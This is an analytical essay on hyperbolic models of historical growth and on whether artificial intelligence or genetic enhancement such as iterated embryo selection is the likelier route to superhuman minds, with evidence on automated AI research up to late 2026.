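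| Year | Population (millions) | Growth on the fitted line | Growth in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22% | 0.25% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.47% | 0.58% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58% | 2.02% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33% | 1.81% |

He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have been ahead when contact resumed around 1500, and they were. The Old World had 4.85 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, and the people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

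Kremer puts the odds of the four inhabited regions falling into this order by chance at 1 in 24. This is modest evidence, since the regions differed in more than size. The Old World, for instance, had far more large animals that people could domesticate. His formula also predicts only about a sixth of the estimated population density for the Americas.

A fuller version of the model explains why the acceleration stopped. Raising children takes time, so once technology improves fast enough, population can't keep up, and incomes rise. Above a certain income, people choose to have fewer children. People still have new ideas, but those ideas no longer lead to a larger population that would produce more of them.

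### Doomsday on 13 November 2026

Three electrical engineers had found the same pattern three decades earlier, without the economics. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their curve in *Science* in 1960. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, recounts, they fitted it to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. The result was

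*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99,

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the calendar year. When *t* reaches 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, the formula divides by zero and population becomes infinite. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, von Foerster didn't believe this would happen and used the equation to get attention for population growth.

| Year | Population on the formula | Actual population | Growth on the formula | Actual growth |
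|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The formula predicted world population well for more than thirty years. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the actual population was higher than the formula predicted. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the population's departure from the formula to around 2000. In early October 2026, about five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives a population of more than a trillion, but the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

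The break appears much earlier in growth rates than in totals. Roodman points out that population growth peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Because population had been above the hyperbolic curve, it took another quarter of a century to drop below it. In 1987, almost twenty years after the peak, Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Anyone checking a hyperbola against the data should therefore compare growth rates as well as totals.

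Falling birth rates explain most of the break. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and about 2.3 in 2020. Even if birth rates had stayed high, the population would soon have fallen behind the formula. Countries with very high fertility have about 50 births a year for every 1,000 people, so a population can't grow by much more than 5 percent a year even if nobody dies. The growth rate given by the formula passed 5 percent in 2007.

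The curve closely fit nearly 2,000 years of data but did not predict any of this. It described how fast the population grew when better technology meant more surviving children, and it stopped fitting the data when technology no longer had that effect.

### Growth in jumps

Hanson thinks history looks more like a few long periods of exponential growth, with jumps between them, than one smooth hyperbola. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) fitted such a sequence to the economist Brad DeLong's estimates of world output. DeLong (1998) relied on population figures for the early periods, since nobody recorded the output of hunter-gatherers. Hanson added the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

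| Period | Doubling time | When it took over | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140 times |

If another jump multiplies the growth rate by one of these factors, the world economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In a revised paper, Hanson (2000) expects a doubling time measured in days. He calculated that if a growth mode with a two-week doubling time began to affect the economy noticeably in 2041, by 2047 it would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

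He dates the jump by assuming that the industrial period will last for about as many doublings as earlier ones. One way of counting doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. Another gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, and the first two had already passed without a jump when he wrote. The estimated speed of growth after the jump also depends on the method. When he added the exponentials instead of letting them blend, the next doubling time ranged from about two and a half weeks to four years.

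His preferred version also overpredicts recent growth. It puts the midpoint of the transition from farming to industry in 2020, when growth should have been halfway between the two rates, or about 5.5 percent a year. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only about 3.7 percent a year.

The most common objection is that a few transitions are too small a sample, and the arithmetic supports it. If every jump is a random draw from the same bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), the three past jumps give a standard 95 percent prediction interval for the next doubling time of three and a half days to seven weeks. But one of those jumps starts from brain size, which Hanson admits is not directly comparable with output. Without that jump, the interval runs from about an hour and a half to seven years, which includes the possibility of no speed-up at all.

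Two jumps therefore show that growth can change speed, but not how fast the next mode would be or whether there will be one. Hanson acknowledges this last uncertainty by making all his forecasts conditional on a faster mode being possible.

### World output and the year 2047

Roodman returned to a single curve, but allowed for bad luck. His estimates of world output begin in 10,000 BC with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019. In his model the growth rate depends on output *Y* as

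growth rate = *sY*ᴮ,

where *s* is a constant. If B is zero, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's simple model. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that doubling the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half. He then added random shocks, so that a plague or a run of inventions in one century alters the centuries that follow.

Roodman ran the fitted model forward from 2019. The median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way, and the chance that this never happens was about 1 in 10⁶⁹. These odds apply only within the model. Roodman calls infinite output impossible and takes the result as a sign that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode.

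He also tested whether each period's output was plausible given everything before it. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of simulated histories, so the model doesn't really account for the Industrial Revolution. All four data points since 1990 were low compared with the simulations.

The recent misfit is larger than it looks on his graph. A smooth version of his curve that reaches infinity in 2047 passes close to actual output in 2019, but it is growing at about 6.4 percent that year, while the world economy had averaged about 3.7 percent since 2000. Output on the curve grows by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2026, but at the average pace of 2000 to 2019 it would grow by only 29 percent. Von Foerster's curve was in much the same position around 1990, when population was still close to the formula but was growing too slowly to stay there.

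A slowdown of a few decades doesn't prove that the long-run acceleration has ended, because a noisy process can run slow for a while and then recover. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. But some economists think that invention has become harder since about 1970, and if they are right, the old trend is unlikely to resume.

### How good are the ancient numbers?

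In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel challenged the evidence itself. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, the historians who compiled most of the figures, admit half-jokingly in a passage Roodman quotes that they occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

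Kremer, Hanson and Roodman also use overlapping data, so they don't provide three independent confirmations. Kremer's population series and Hanson's output series share most of their ancient figures, and Roodman starts from the same estimate of 4 million people in 10,000 BC.

Garfinkel grants that growth sped up greatly around the Industrial Revolution, but denies that there is good evidence of steady acceleration before it. He argues that a one-off change from farming to industry, lasting a few centuries, explains the data at least as well and gives less reason to expect growth to speed up again. When he fitted a curve to the population estimates up to 1700, the exponent that corresponds to Roodman's B came out between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. The data therefore can't rule out either ordinary exponential growth, which corresponds to an exponent of zero, or substantial acceleration.

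A comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, evidently by Roodman, argues that Garfinkel's test of whether growth is proportional to size was too strict, since any B above zero leads to infinity in finite time. This is mathematically correct, though with a small B it could take a very long time.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a simpler argument for early acceleration. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have multiplied 13,000 times over the previous 10,000 years. Nobody thinks it grew that much, so growth must have sped up well before factories existed. But Christiano conceded that the result depends heavily on the estimate for the year 0. If population only doubled between the year 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase, which is far more plausible. He accepted that the figures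 from the year 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration.

Garfinkel seems to have the stronger argument about antiquity. That weakens the claim that growth has followed a smooth hyperbola since the invention of farming, one that reaches infinity in the twenty-first century. It weakens Hanson's picture much less, because if the rise of industry was a one-off jump in growth, it shows that such jumps are possible. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* likewise says that a history of growth modes raises the question of whether a still faster one is possible.

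### Mending the loop

Christiano concluded "maybe, maybe not", but still considered this an important change from assuming that the future will be like the recent past. That seems about right. Growth of 3 or 4 percent a year feels normal only because everyone now alive grew up with it. An economist in 1700 who expected the next three centuries to resemble the previous three would have been badly wrong, and we don't need precise data to know that. The record shows that growth has changed speed by a large factor at least once, but not that it must do so again.

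Kremer's model gives a more specific reason to think growth could accelerate again. In the model, new ideas raised output, higher output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) plots how the time the world economy took to double shrank, and argues that this trend ended around 1960 because more money no longer led to more researchers. If people could build machines that did research, more money would again lead to more researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* similarly observes that the slow pace of human reproduction might stop limiting growth if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour.

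Suppose that machines do all the research, that their number grows in step with the economy, and that the economy's growth rate is proportional to their number. An economy growing at 3 percent a year takes about 23 years to double. It then has twice as many researchers, so it grows at 6 percent and doubles again in less than 12 years, then in less than 6. If this pattern continues, the doubling times add up to about 46 years, when output in this model becomes infinite.

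This calculation assumes that ideas don't get harder to find and that invention needs nothing except thinkers. It also assumes that the economy can produce thinkers quickly and in any number. Genetically enhanced people wouldn't meet that last condition unless parents had many more children, and even then their number would grow slowly. Machines that only make human researchers somewhat more productive wouldn't meet it either, because the number of humans would still limit how much research gets done.

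## The case that artificial intelligence is the most likely route

Machines can restart the loop between researchers and ideas only if they can replace human researchers, so they must think at least as well as people. The case for AI starts with the claim that human-level AI is possible. Supporters then argue that a machine would be far easier to copy, speed up and improve than a brain, and that AI is already advancing faster than any other route to superintelligence.

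### Why human-level AI seems possible

Chalmers gives two arguments. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ appears to be one, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. The second premise assumes that a computer can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy. The third is close to true by definition, since an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour.

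Several philosophers and scientists have denied that a computer could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

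Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer. If Penrose is right, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same quantum processes as the brain. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Today's language models are networks of roughly that kind, so his objection barely applies to them.

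The reply to Penrose shows that human-level AI would still be possible if thinking needs exotic physics, but Chalmers would then have much less reason to expect it "before long". Nobody yet knows how to build a device that uses such physics, and the computers that AI companies now buy by the million would be the wrong equipment.

John Searle raised a different worry, that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. Chalmers disagrees, but his argument here doesn't depend on it. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because machines that produce superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had any inner mental life. That seems right for this purpose, since an intelligence explosion needs working designs for better machines, and a design works equally well if its designer didn't understand it.

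The remaining view is that something nonphysical steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for a form this strong. He adds that people know too little about the brain to treat the matter as settled.

His evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent can answer that evolution got extraordinarily lucky. This is harder to rule out than it sounds, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this warning in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the online notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarize.

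Bostrom also roughly estimated how much computing it would take to rerun evolution, and concluded that it would be too expensive for at least a century. A commenter in the reading group compared his estimate with what $500 billion of supercomputers could do in a year, and found that they would fall short by 10 to 20 orders of magnitude. But the commenter pointed out that programmers don't have to wait for random mutations. The standard way of training a neural network calculates how to adjust every connection at once, which might by itself save ten orders of magnitude.

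Both arguments make it hard to call human-level AI impossible, but neither shows when it will arrive. Chalmers admitted in 2010 that every approach to AI had proved surprisingly difficult and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He doubted that anyone would write an intelligent program line by line, but thought a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce one. Developers have since made nearly all their progress with machine learning.

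### What engineers can do with a machine but not with a brain

A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and train, and nobody can copy the result. Once a company has trained one good artificial researcher, it can run as many copies as its computers can handle. According to *Superintelligence 5*, notes from the same reading group, Bostrom adds that copies could have the same goals and, in some designs, share memories. However, copies of one program also have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them lack the varied training and hunches of a thousand people. Copying is most useful for work that divides easily into separate pieces.

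Speed is the advantage with the most dramatic numbers. Bostrom estimates that electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and that signals travel between them about two million times faster. A machine wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, because a brain has billions of neurons working at once, and a computer may need many steps to match what one of them does. But even a mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human one would do a year's thinking in under an hour, though it would still have to wait for the results of its experiments.

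Engineers can also cheaply copy a program, change the copy, test it and discard it if it is worse than the original. Surgeons cannot do this with a patient's brain. This advantage is somewhat limited because what a language model has learned is stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can fully interpret, so engineers mostly change a model by training it further and seeing what happens.

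A computer can be far larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. More hardware doesn't guarantee more intelligence (an elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a person's), but developers who find a design that improves with size can keep enlarging it for as long as they can pay for the chips and electricity.

AI's most important advantage for a feedback loop is probably its short generation time. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost immediately. The slowest step is training, which can take three months or more. Suppose each round takes three months and makes the system only 2 percent better. After 100 rounds, which would take 25 years, or about one human generation, the system would be roughly seven times better. To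 match that, a genetic enhancement programme would need a sevenfold gain in a single generation of children, unless it could fit many rounds of selection into one generation, as Bostrom thinks it might.

AI also attracts heavy investment. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the leading AI companies are spending a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Program did together. The technology itself doesn't guarantee this funding, and investors could leave if they lose faith. But while the funding lasts, it pays for more researchers and experiments than any other route has.

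Most of these advantages apply only after somebody has built a machine worth copying, so they don't refute Vinge's view that amplifying human intelligence would be an easier way to create a superhuman mind in the first place.

### How Bostrom ranked the routes

Bostrom compared five routes in the second chapter of his book. The table draws partly on *SRG 4*, the reading group's notes on the later part of that chapter.

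| Route | Bostrom's judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Fairly likely to get there first | Machines have much higher limits than brains, though the path is unclear and progress may come in jumps |
| Whole brain emulation | Likely to work eventually | It needs better scanning, modelling and hardware, but no new theory |
| Biological enhancement | Clearly feasible, but gradual | Genetic methods might make the average person smarter than anyone who has ever lived |
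| Brain implants | Unlikely | Surgery is risky, and eyes and ears already get information into the brain very well |
| Networks and organizations | A help to the other routes | Communication and institutions are already improving bit by bit |

Bostrom thinks the path to AI is less clear than the paths to emulation and enhancement, yet he expects AI to reach superintelligence first. These views are compatible because the surest route need not be the fastest. Suppose, with invented figures, that genetic enhancement has a 95 percent chance of producing superhuman minds but can't do so before 2080, while AI has a 70 percent chance of doing so by 2050. Enhancement is then more likely to succeed eventually, but AI is still more likely to succeed first.

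His other reason is that work on the rival routes would help AI. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, written for The Conversation in the same year as the book, he argues that neuroscientists trying to emulate a brain would probably learn enough to inspire a brain-like AI before they finished. Enhanced humans would also hasten AI, because they would be better computer scientists. Bostrom nevertheless favours enhancing people first, because he would like more competent humans to oversee the arrival of machine intelligence.

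Experts disagreed about emulation. In a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, 46 percent of participants at conferences on general AI named it among the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, but none of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI authors did. The question didn't mention genetic enhancement or implants, so the survey can't show how respondents would have ranked AI against them.

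Chalmers suspects that enhanced brains would be "at best a first stage" because enhanced people who still think with brain cells are limited by the speed of those cells, and probably by how the brain is organized. Past some point, systems without brains would be faster and more intelligent.

The claim about speed is hard to dispute, but the one about organization is more of a guess, because nobody knows how far a brain can improve before its layout limits it. If that limit is far above the level of the cleverest people alive, the "first stage" could itself include superintelligent minds.

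Chalmers's argument also concerns the final stage of an intelligence explosion and leaves open how one would begin. If genetically enhanced scientists build a superintelligent machine in 2090, he will have been right about the final stage, but the cycle of improvement will have started with people. Anyone deciding which research to watch over the next twenty years needs to know where it starts.

### Machines that do AI research

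The most prominent recent argument for AI as the starting point is the paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that gain when investors expect rapid progress, but they are also asking governments to supervise those companies more closely, which would not obviously help their business.

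The paper argues that AI research is likely to be among the first kinds of work that AI automates, because it takes place almost entirely on computers and often has clear measures of success. AI companies also have detailed records of how their staff do this research, and any company that automated it would gain a large lead over its competitors. The paper doesn't compare AI with genetic enhancement or the other routes.

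Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements, because better hardware requires factories and other construction that take years. Good and Chollet left open whether designing better minds is more like playing Go or discovering a drug. Chan and colleagues consider it closer to Go, because an AI system can change some code, run a test and quickly see whether the change helped. However, a test on a small model may not show what will happen in a very large one.

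They estimate that a single developer could soon have the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They reckon that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would cover a day's work by 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies now employ.

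This estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's systems, and it counts all the computing power OpenAI uses to run models, including the part that serves its customers. The result is very sensitive to the first assumption. If an expert-level system had to think much longer and needed 5 billion tokens for a day's work, the same computers would support only 2,000 researchers. Developers would probably reduce the computing power needed over time, but the millions of researchers might not appear as soon as the first expert-level system did.

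To assess whether the loop would then sustain itself, Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for returns to research, where anything above 1 means that progress speeds up. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage of computing power would stop the process, that there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that Chan and colleagues consider an explosion far from certain. They conclude that there is a coherent path to one that fits the existing evidence, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't show that an explosion will happen.

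### How far AI had come by late 2026

*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers interpret the use of AI in AI research differently. Some see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others see ordinary tools, much like the spreadsheets that replaced paper.

Anthropic's published figures about itself support the first group. It reports that AI wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. Its R&D Automation Index, which tracks the share of research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and no outsider has reproduced them.

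Even if the 26 percent figure is accurate, it doesn't mean research goes much faster. Suppose the automated work used to fill 26 percent of everyone's time and now takes none, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 74 percent as long, so research is about 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast this way, AI would have to take over 90 percent of the work. The index matters mostly because it rose so much in five months.

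OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September 2026, when it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people still direct the work. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the 22-author paper, describes OpenAI's systems as "routinely" completing tasks of that length. The systems were less independent than this suggests, as Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6, OpenAI's newest model, fails some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can finish.

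METR, a nonprofit outside the AI companies, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a given AI system completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts this "time horizon" at about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. By May 2026 METR was reporting at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it warned that its tasks were no longer hard enough to give reliable figures above that level.

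A system with a 50 percent success rate is also far from being able to work alone. If a project consists of ten such tasks in a row and nobody checks the results, the chance that all ten succeed is about one in a thousand. When a failure is easy to spot, the system can try again, so the measure is most informative about work that is easy to check.

Chan and colleagues use METR's trend to make their most specific forecast, that by the middle of 2028 AI may be able to complete research projects lasting several months. They call such extrapolations tentative, and the result depends heavily on the doubling time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months at first, and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would reach about four working years by June 2028 if it doubled every three months, but only about six working weeks if it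 doubled every seven.

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores about 126 on it, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scores 167. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so there was no sign of a slowdown by September 2026. But no point on the scale marks human-level intelligence, let alone superintelligence, and a higher score means only that a model does better on the kinds of questions in the tests.

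### The evidence on the other side

Tests of open-ended research have gone less well. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers by human scientists. The agents did all the engineering themselves and wrote up their results. The scientists assessed the agents' papers and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

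These are only two cases, and both companies have since released stronger models. The judges knew the questions better than anyone, but they were comparing the answers with their own work. Still, the result fits the other evidence well. The agents succeeded at the part of research that has quick, clear feedback, and failed where they had to produce something experts would find worth publishing. Chan and colleagues note that an automated system did get a paper through peer review, but for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower.

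Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that a system needs to learn how the physical world works, and that it can't learn this well from text.

LeCun works on AI himself and expects a different design to succeed, so his view doesn't support genetic enhancement or any other biological route. If he is right, the companies are spending enormous sums on the wrong kind of machine, and the trends in their test scores are of little use in predicting when the right kind will appear. The steady rise in those scores is evidence that language models are still improving, but it doesn't refute his claim, because a method can keep getting better at many tasks and never master the ones he has in mind.

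### Moving fastest and getting there

The claim that AI is the fastest-moving route to superhuman minds is easily confused with the claim that AI will reach superintelligence.

The evidence that AI is the most likely route is strong. In three years, AI systems went from completing tasks that take people a few minutes to completing tasks that take many hours, whereas a genetically enhanced child conceived today would not start a research career until about 2050. Overturning this claim would require the time horizon and Epoch's index to stay flat for several years while another route began to produce minds that did better research than unaided people. A long international ban on AI development could also put another route ahead, but that would not be evidence about what AI could have done.

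The second claim has much weaker support, since rapid improvement can still follow an S-curve. AI might become as capable as a good research assistant, or even an excellent scientist, and then level off. Slow progress in genetics has no bearing on whether that will happen.

A better test would be to repeat the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues every year with the newest models, many more papers, and judges who don't know which papers a machine wrote. If experts were still rejecting the machines' papers in the 2030s, after developers had spent far more on computing and the coding tests had become trivial, that would be good evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't turn into skill at research. It would support LeCun's view of language models. The case for AI as a whole would weaken only if several quite different designs stalled at a similar level, or if neuroscientists found something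 in the brain that no engineer could build. In that last case, superhuman minds would have to be made of living cells.

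## The case that genetic enhancement could produce superhuman minds

Proponents of genetic enhancement want to build on the human mind, which already works, rather than redesign the brain. They would combine in one person many of the small genetic differences that make some people cleverer than others. They expect that this could eventually produce someone cleverer than anyone who has ever lived.

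### How small genetic differences add up

The physicist Stephen Hsu sets out the evidence in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), starting with studies of families. The IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at 0.77, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no connection. The correlation is 0.47 for siblings raised together and 0.05 for adoptive siblings, who share a home but no biological parents. Geneticists use such comparisons to estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes. Hsu puts the heritability of adult IQ at more than half.

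That estimate applies to people who had enough food and schooling. Heritability can be much lower among people who grew up in poverty, and the rise in average IQ scores that Hanson pointed to is far too fast for genes to be the cause.

No single gene makes much difference to intelligence. Hsu estimates that roughly 10,000 variants, or places where people's DNA differs, produce its normal range. The count is rough because the noise in his data was larger than the signal. The variants' effects seem mostly to add up instead of depending on one another, since relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share.

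A polygenic score turns these small effects into a prediction. Researchers compare the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people to estimate how strongly each variant is associated with higher or lower results. To score a new genome, they count its copies of each variant (0, 1 or 2), multiply each count by the estimated effect and add up the results. If three variants have estimated effects of +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 points per copy, someone with two copies of the first, none of the second and one of the third scores (2 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.1) − (1 × 0.2) = 0.4.

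A genetic score can predict well without capturing what genes do. For example, a variant that happens to be more common in families living near good schools will correlate with better results even if it has no effect on the brain. Comparing siblings removes most of this error because they share a home and ancestors. According to Emily Merchant, in a UC Davis article about her work, the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15 percent of the differences among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 percent of those among siblings. Parents choosing between their own embryos need the sibling figure, which is why Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* stresses testing within families.

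### Choosing the best of ten embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilize several eggs in a laboratory and then transfer an embryo to the womb. Embryo selection adds a step in which technicians take a few cells from each embryo and read their DNA, so that the parents can pick the embryo with the best score. Compared with picking at random, the expected gain is

gain = *L* × *r* × *S*.

- *L* is the average lead of the best of *n* embryos, in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread). For a bell curve it is 1.16 with five embryos, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000.
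- *r* is the score's accuracy within families, meaning its correlation with IQ among siblings.
- *S* is the spread of IQ among siblings. The spread in the whole population is 15 points, and a correlation of 0.47 between siblings reduces it to 15 × √(1 − 0.47), or about 11.

The chosen embryo leads its siblings by *L* standard deviations on the score, but only a fraction *r* of that lead carries over to IQ.

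Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, calculated how much selection could raise intelligence if scientists could read its genetic part perfectly. According to the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed that siblings' genetic potential has a spread of 7.5 IQ points. Their table gives a gain of 4.2 points for choosing the best of two embryos, 11.5 for the best of ten, 18.8 for the best of 100 and 24.3 for the best of 1,000.

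Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, used an existing genetic predictor that explained 4.3 percent of the variation in IQ. They took the genomes of Greek men whose cognitive ability had been measured, paired them at random as if they were couples, and simulated the embryos each pair might produce. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing from five, the typical number in an IVF cycle, gained about 2.5.

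Predictors have probably improved since then. In September 2026 the startup Nucleus Genomics claimed that its score explains about 19 percent of the differences between siblings, according to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026). For ten embryos, a weak predictor that explains 4 percent (*r* = 0.2) gives 1.54 × 0.2 × 11 = 3.4 points. A strong predictor that explains 19 percent (*r* = 0.436) gives 1.54 × 0.436 × 11 = 7.4 points. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of embryos.

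| Predictor | Sibling differences explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (2019) | 4% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| Strong (claimed in 2026) | 19% | 5.6 | 7.4 | 12.0 | 15.5 |
| Perfect reading of the genes | 46% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

A better predictor helps more than extra embryos do. Going from ten embryos to 1,000 only about doubles the gain (Karavani and colleagues' rougher formula gives a factor of 1.7), while going from the weak predictor to the strong one more than doubles it without requiring more eggs.

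These are averages, and individual children would vary a lot. Karavani and colleagues considered average parents who choose from ten embryos using a score that explains 15 percent of the variation in IQ. Their child's expected IQ is about 106, but the 95 percent range runs from 88 to 125, and there is about a one in four chance that the child will be below average.

The gain also shrinks because IVF often fails. The top embryo may not survive freezing or may not implant, so the parents have to use the second best. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis, modelled these losses with data from two groups of IVF patients and a score from 2016. A gain of about 3 points from ten embryos fell to an average of 0.39 points in one group and 0.68 in the other, partly because many patients started with few usable embryos.

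### Ten generations in a laboratory

Proposals for larger gains mostly depend on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, which can turn into other kinds of cell. A woman could then have hundreds of embryos to choose from instead of five. On its own this would add only a few points, as the table shows, but it would also make it possible to breed embryos from other embryos. Shulman and Bostrom call this iterated embryo selection. Laboratory workers would

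1. read the DNA of a batch of embryos and select the best,
2. take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm, which they hope would take six months or less,
3. combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos, and
4. repeat until the genetic changes are large.

The idea may be older than their paper. A forum post, *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, traces it to a 1998 article by the geneticists Haley and Visscher.

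Repeated selection works better than choosing from one large batch because each round combines the selected embryos' genes in ways the first couple could not have produced. With perfect prediction, choosing one embryo in 1,000 gains 24 IQ points, while three rounds of choosing one in ten could gain up to about 35. In the same table, Shulman and Bostrom put the gain from five such rounds at less than 65 points and from ten at less than 130, because they expected diminishing returns. Ten rounds at six months each would take five years, compared with 250 years or more for ten ordinary generations.

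The predictors that companies now claim to have would produce much smaller gains. Ten rounds of selection at 7.4 points each would add 74 points, so donors with an average IQ of 100 would produce children who average at most 174. That is extraordinarily high, but some people have probably already been that intelligent. Donors with a genetic average of 130 might produce children just over 200. Even these figures are optimistic, because each round of selection leaves less genetic variation for the next. The score would also become less accurate, because many of the variants it counts have no effect themselves but sit near ones that do, and each reshuffling of the DNA separates some of these pairs.

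There are biological and social drawbacks too. Breeding repeatedly from a few donors brings out harmful recessive genes, so the laboratory would need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove those genes. The children would then be less closely related to the parents who raised them, which Shulman and Bostrom think would put many people off.

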